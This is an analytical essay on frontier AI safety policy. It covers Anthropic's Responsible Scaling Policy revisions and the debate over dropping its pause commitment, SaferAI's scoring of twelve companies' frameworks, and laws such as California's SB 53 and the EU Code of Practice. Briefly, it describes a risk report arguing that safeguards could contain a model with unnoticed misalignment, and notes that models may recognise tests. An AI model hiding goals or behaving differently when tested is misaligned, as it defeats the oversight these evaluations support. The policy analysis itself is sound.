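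Habryka's main complaint was about trust. He wrote that Anthropic employees had told him on more than a dozen occasions that the RSP tied the company's hands. In his view, nobody has committed to pausing if they can rewrite the commitment whenever it becomes inconvenient. He compared it to a website that promises never to share users' private messages, then changes its privacy policy under a clause that allows this and shares them. Habryka had also correctly predicted that Anthropic would change its ASL-4 security standard before it had to meet it, because he thought protection against states was out of reach.

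Karnofsky replied that "anytime" poorly described a change he had been pushing for since February 2025, three months before Anthropic activated ASL-3. He wanted revisions to be somewhat difficult, but he wanted people to judge them on their merits instead of assuming that any loosening was wrong. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression of a binding promise. His answer explains why a company might want to revise its policy, but it does not help an outsider who relied on the old one.

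Evan Hubinger, who had argued in 2023 that RSPs were "pauses done right", maintained that the old text had been clear about when Anthropic would pause. But he now advised people to put less weight on the original strategy. He said it had always depended on governments turning RSPs into regulation, which had become extremely unlikely, so version 3.0 relied on transparency instead. This is a significant concession, since the main answer to critics in 2023 had been that voluntary promises would lead to binding rules. Several governments now require developers to publish safety frameworks, but Karnofsky acknowledged that none had come close to requiring a pause.

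Habryka concluded that if-then commitments were dead and that people worried about AI should campaign for direct limits on its development. Karnofsky drew nearly the opposite lesson, because he thought that political support for slowing AI, which had fallen well short of his hopes, counted even more heavily against campaigns for an immediate pause than against if-then commitments. He added that a global pause in 2023 would have blocked a lot of useful safety research while preventing almost no catastrophic risk.

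Williams and Freund at first viewed version 3.0 rather negatively but became more favourable. They thought that dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies might weaken their own policies without adding the same disclosures. A pause would have alarmed the public in a way that a Risk Report cannot. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. Their remaining concern was that Anthropic sets its own goals and grades its own work. They suggested promises that Anthropic could still easily make alone, such as requiring board approval to release models above a certain capability.

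### From version 3.1 to the delay of November 2026

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, guarantees the complete Risk Report to at least 200 employees, whereas previously all staff with ordinary clearance were to receive it. In the current text, Anthropic also says it "would strongly consider pausing" in situations its remaining commitments do not cover.

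The threshold for automated research has moved the most. In 2025, a model that could replace an entry-level researcher was enough to require an affirmative case. Under version 3.4, the threshold is crossed only if Anthropic's models can replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if the overall pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation. Doubling is a demanding test, because if a normal year multiplies the effective scale of AI ninefold, a year at double the pace would multiply it 81-fold. The test also isn't met if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down enough to keep overall progress level. Anthropic chose this threshold because it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which has proved hard to define. But the change means that the strong argument is due much later than the affirmative case was.

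Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) resembles what a proof-first regulator might ask for. Its section on misalignment, meaning models that act on goals their developers did not intend, builds a case from eight claims. These include that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophe if a model has a pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. The report lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. It also includes a review of the argument by Claude, which is hardly independent because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

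In November, as Anthropic prepared to go public, the Financial Times reported that the company had activated part of its RSP, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, criticised Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the companies. It would also let the government block risky training and make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still considered a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.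 He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

This proposal would make the developer produce the evidence, but building would remain the default. A power to block training is weaker than a licence requirement because the developer may proceed until officials object. Unclear evidence would therefore still favour the developer, unless the law let officials block a training run simply because the case for its safety was poor. The fixed waiting period would apply even if nobody had found a danger, but it could end before anyone had shown that the model was safe. On paper, Anthropic's RSP recommends a stricter standard for the industry than its chief executive's outline does, but the outline is meant to become law.

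According to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Anthropic also postponed the release of its newest model to develop better protections, and Amodei said the delay could continue if progress was unsatisfactory by January. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, likewise described a pause in general release, but the headline of Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, refers to a delay in training. The difference matters because the 2023 promise covered both training and release, and a company that holds back a release can still use the model itself.

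Karnofsky had written in February that no leading company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like the RSP. Six weeks is probably too short to prove him wrong. But Anthropic did hold back a model nine months after dropping its promise to do so, which somewhat supports his view that a company can act cautiously without binding itself in advance. Not being bound also leaves the company to decide when its own safeguards are good enough.

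## How outside reviewers and new laws treat the frameworks

Anthropic decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough, so outsiders have mostly had to judge it, like its rivals, by what it puts in writing. The most detailed attempt comes from Siméon Campos's organisation, SaferAI. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026) scored the frameworks of twelve companies that had promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish one. Six other companies made the same promise but published no framework.

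### SaferAI's scores for twelve companies

The researchers used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: finding risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance. The researchers scored every company on every criterion, giving 780 scores in total, on a scale from 0 percent if a framework did not mention the subject to 100 percent if its treatment was exemplary. Firm commitments, such as "we will", scored higher than tentative ones, such as "we may consider".

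Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33, and Cohere scored lowest with 8. The median was 18 percent. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 51 percent, which suggests that many of the gaps are by choice.

The 51 percent is probably an underestimate. For risk analysis, the study puts the combined best practice at 28 percent, the same as OpenAI's score alone. But OpenAI did not lead on every risk analysis criterion. It scored 10 percent on defining how secure a model must be, while G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90. The true combined score must therefore be higher, both for risk analysis and overall. Stelling and colleagues suggest the low score may mean that good methods for analysing AI risk do not exist yet. They may be right, but companies could score above 28 percent by using what their rivals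 have already written.

Several of the criteria bear directly on the burden of proof.

| What a framework should contain | Best score | The rest of the field |
|---|---|---|
| The largest acceptable risk, as a probability and a severity | 10% | No company gave one |
| A process for finding kinds of risk that nobody has listed | 10% | Eight of twelve scored 0% |
| Reasons to think the required safeguards keep risk within the tolerance | 50% (Google DeepMind) | Nine scored 10% or less |
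| A clear policy of halting development if safeguards fall short | 50% (four companies) | Eight scored 25% or less |
| Outside checks that the protections against misuse are sufficient | 25% (OpenAI, G42) | Little or nothing |
| A promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings | 0% | No company made one |

No company reached 25 percent on defining a risk tolerance. Meta came closest, with 22, because it listed the catastrophic outcomes it wanted to prevent. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not say what probability of such harm it would accept. Companies have described the harms they want to prevent without stating how unlikely those harms must be, so a developer that wanted to prove its model safe enough would have no standard of its own to meet.

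OpenAI once handled unknown risks better. An early version of its Preparedness Framework included a team effort to find new categories of risk, but later versions dropped it.

The promises to pause were mostly hedged. xAI wrote that it "may" temporarily shut down a system. Meta promised to stop development if its safeguards failed, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a threat on its list, so the promise might not cover a second model with the same dangerous ability.

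Several other frameworks also judge risk relative to competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic both had such provisions, and Google DeepMind added one in September 2025. This makes sense for a single decision, because holding back a model prevents little harm if a rival has already released an equally dangerous one without protections. But every company can reason this way, and then each can show that it adds little risk while nobody has to show that the total is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues add that when one company lowers its standards, it also lowers the baseline for the others. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counters that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage.

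Companies have also removed thresholds at suspicious times. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, and the final framework, published in August, omitted the capability thresholds. Google DeepMind's framework once gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of a dangerous acceleration in AI research, but the next version referred only to "historical rates". Stelling and colleagues found no clear public justification for these changes, and contrasted them with Anthropic's long explanation for version 3.0 of its RSP.

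The reviewers did not score version 3.0. Anthropic's 34 percent is for version 2.2, from May 2025, which still contained the pause commitment. Even that version earned only half marks for its policy on halting development, partly because its wording was weaker for models already in use than for training. The current policy might score lower on pausing and higher on disclosure, but its total can't be inferred from the 34 percent.

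### Deriving the trigger from a risk tolerance

SaferAI criticizes capability thresholds but does not reject if-then commitments. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), the basis for SaferAI's scores, keeps the if-then form and credits it to Holden Karnofsky. It objects only to triggers not tied to a stated level of risk.

Under this method, the developer starts with a risk tolerance, such as less than a 1 percent chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage. It then works out the steps by which a model could lead to that damage, and experts estimate the probability of each. The developer uses this analysis to set thresholds for two indicators. The "key risk indicator" measures danger, usually through a test of the model's abilities, and the "key control indicator" measures how well the safeguards work. If the model reaches the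 risk threshold, the safeguards must meet the control threshold. If they cannot, development stops until they can.

In the paper's fictional example, a model that scores 60 percent on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, needs a particular level of security to keep the risk within the tolerance.

Any two of the tolerance, the risk threshold and the control threshold determine the third. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model without safeguards would create a 10 percent annual chance of the damage. To meet a 1 percent tolerance, the safeguards must cut that chance at least tenfold. If a more capable model would create a 20 percent chance, the cut must be at least twentyfold. A company whose best safeguards achieve only a tenfold cut has to stop at the weaker model. Campos and colleagues expect this to be the usual situation, because developers have few safeguards against the worst risks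 and can more easily limit their models' capabilities.

They think regulators should ideally set the tolerance through a democratic process. The US Federal Aviation Administration allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Until a regulator sets a figure for AI, they want each developer to publish its own, consult the public about it and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries.

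For the most capable models, the method comes close to a proof-first rule. Once a model's abilities are dangerous enough, testing them can no longer show that the model is safe, and the developer needs positive evidence that it will not cause harm. Campos and colleagues acknowledged that, as of early 2025, nobody had demonstrated a way to produce such evidence with strong guarantees for large language models. They asked developers for credible plans to develop one. Read strictly, their rule that development stops when safeguards fall short would halt work on these models until such a method exists.

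This method addresses Campos's 2023 complaint about missing numbers and shifts some of the burden of proof to the developer, who has to justify its thresholds, preferably before the main training run. But like earlier if-then rules, it requires no extra safeguards for a model that tests below the risk threshold, even if the test is weak. To reduce this problem, Campos and colleagues want tests designed to give an upper bound on a model's abilities, and independent outsiders to vet the methods and run their own tests.

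The estimates are a harder problem because, as the paper concedes, current methods make it difficult to link test scores to real-world harm. If experts put a risk at 0.5 percent and the true figure is ten times higher, a model that appears to meet a 1 percent tolerance exceeds it fivefold. A company could also choose experts who are likely to give it a low number. Still, outsiders could dispute a specific estimate and the steps that led to it more easily than a phrase like "very low."

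### Limits of the scores, and other reviews

SaferAI graded the companies' written frameworks, which may make their conduct look better or worse than it is. xAI, for example, had committed to sharing its test results but released Grok 4 without the report that normally contains them. Another company may have better safeguards than its framework describes. The scores also measure whether a framework describes a process, so a company can earn marks for setting thresholds even if they are far too high to catch anything.

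Companies outside the leading five earned the top mark on 24 of the 65 criteria. They may have useful practices to copy, or they may find it easier to make promises that, with weaker models, they are unlikely to have to keep.

The scoring involves judgment too. SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, 21 percent to 20, while the tracker AI Lab Watch, which also looks at research and other conduct, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5. Campos, a leading critic of RSPs, co-wrote both the study and the framework that supplied its criteria. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Stelling and colleagues disclosed the work for G42 and published their reasons for every score, so readers can check them. Still, someone who rejects SaferAI's idea of good risk management has little reason to accept the totals, even if individual observations, such as the absence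 of a stated probability, are hard to dispute.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, assesses companies' conduct as well as their documents. Seven experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June, so their grades, unlike SaferAI's, reflect Anthropic's change of policy in February. Anthropic still came first, with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Anthropic received a B− for safety frameworks alone.

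The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute advised Anthropic to reverse the change, which would restore its promise to pause, and to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk, so that outsiders could see when a pause was due.

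This agreement with SaferAI is weaker support than it looks, because the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators for its section on frameworks and drew on SaferAI's evidence, although the institute's own panel gave the grades.

According to the index, none of the companies had run human uplift trials on the flagship models it covered. These trials resemble Karnofsky's ideal comparison of people with and without a model's help. Almost none of the companies had obtained a truly independent review of their safety tests, and OpenAI disclosed that outside testing finished only after a period of wide internal use. Critics can argue that companies would produce better evidence sooner if they could not proceed without it. Defenders can respond by pointing to Anthropic's laboratory trial, which was inconclusive.

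By July, Anthropic and OpenAI had also endorsed an option to slow or pause development, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped together on verifiable terms. According to the Future of Life Institute, the proposals did not define what would start or end a pause, or who would decide.

In April 2026, the University of California, Berkeley, assessed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta against priority practices for general-purpose AI. The university found that the companies followed the practices to varying degrees and called for better documentation and controls, including in assessing risks and managing models after release, according to eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). This finding supports the general complaint that the companies' practices have gaps, but it does not settle who should bear the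 burden of proof.

### Whether the law fixed the wrong default

Akash Wasil warned in 2023 that governments might copy RSPs and write their default into law. California came close to doing so in 2025, when it passed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). The law requires large developers of leading models to publish a framework describing how they manage risk, including risk from models they use only internally. A company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation.

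The Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), explains that legislators who act too early may lock in rules that do not work, while those who wait may leave the public exposed to serious harm. The law therefore relies on companies, which have much of the expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and it gives public bodies the means to check their claims. The evidence is meant to inform stricter or better rules later.

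So a developer in California has to publish its approach and follow it, but does not first have to show that the risk is acceptable. Wasil's warning was largely right about this law. SB 53 improves on a voluntary policy because breaking a promise can now cost money, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. A company can hardly violate a framework that says "we may consider stopping" instead of "we will stop", and SaferAI found a lot of such noncommittal wording.

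A company can also put its legal commitments in a different document from its more ambitious ones. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework, which Stelling and colleagues considered less comprehensive than the RSP. If regulators hold Anthropic only to the compliance document, the promises in the RSP remain voluntary.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take a similar approach. Singer and colleagues describe both states' frameworks as inspired by California's. Both laws require developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, without requiring them to prove safety first.

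The European Union's AI Act goes further, placing duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. A company can demonstrate compliance by signing a Code of Practice. Signatories must submit their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, and the frameworks must meet set criteria. In a template that separates the Code's requirements from SB 53's, METR (2025) reads the Code as requiring a company to describe how it will carry out its commitments to assess and reduce risk. The framework must also be state of the art, so a company cannot comply by writing a lax one and following it.

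The Code also requires signatories to put safeguards in place "to ensure systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable", as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025). According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the company has to determine whether the risk is acceptable, using levels of risk linked to the model's capabilities and a safety margin for uncertainty. If the risk is unacceptable, or the company can reasonably foresee that it will become so, the company must restrict the model's deployment or not deploy it. After adding safeguards, it has to repeat the assessment.

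The safety margin matters most for the burden of proof because it makes unclear evidence count against release. In May 2025, Anthropic could not show that the risk was low or that it was high. Under a safety margin, a company in that position could not release a model just because no one had proved it dangerous. It would have to conclude that the risk was acceptable even after allowing for what it did not know.

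That is fairly close to the rule Wasil wanted, except that the company rather than a government body decides, with independent evaluators playing a key role. How strict the Code is will depend on what the AI Office treats as "acceptable". The duty to hold back applies most clearly to deployment, so it protects less against dangers that arise during training or internal use.

Karnofsky had predicted that legislators would treat the industry's standard as a minimum where strict rules had political support. Europe's Code fits that prediction better than California's law does. The rules seem to have had some effect on what companies write. As the American and European deadlines approached, five of the companies in the Future of Life Institute's index published fuller frameworks, but the reviewers found that thresholds were rarely quantitative.

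The US government has also stopped a model without using a framework law. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its public release, under an export-control directive that cited national security. The Future of Life Institute reports that similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model. Officials could act quickly once they saw a danger, but until then Anthropic was free to release the model.
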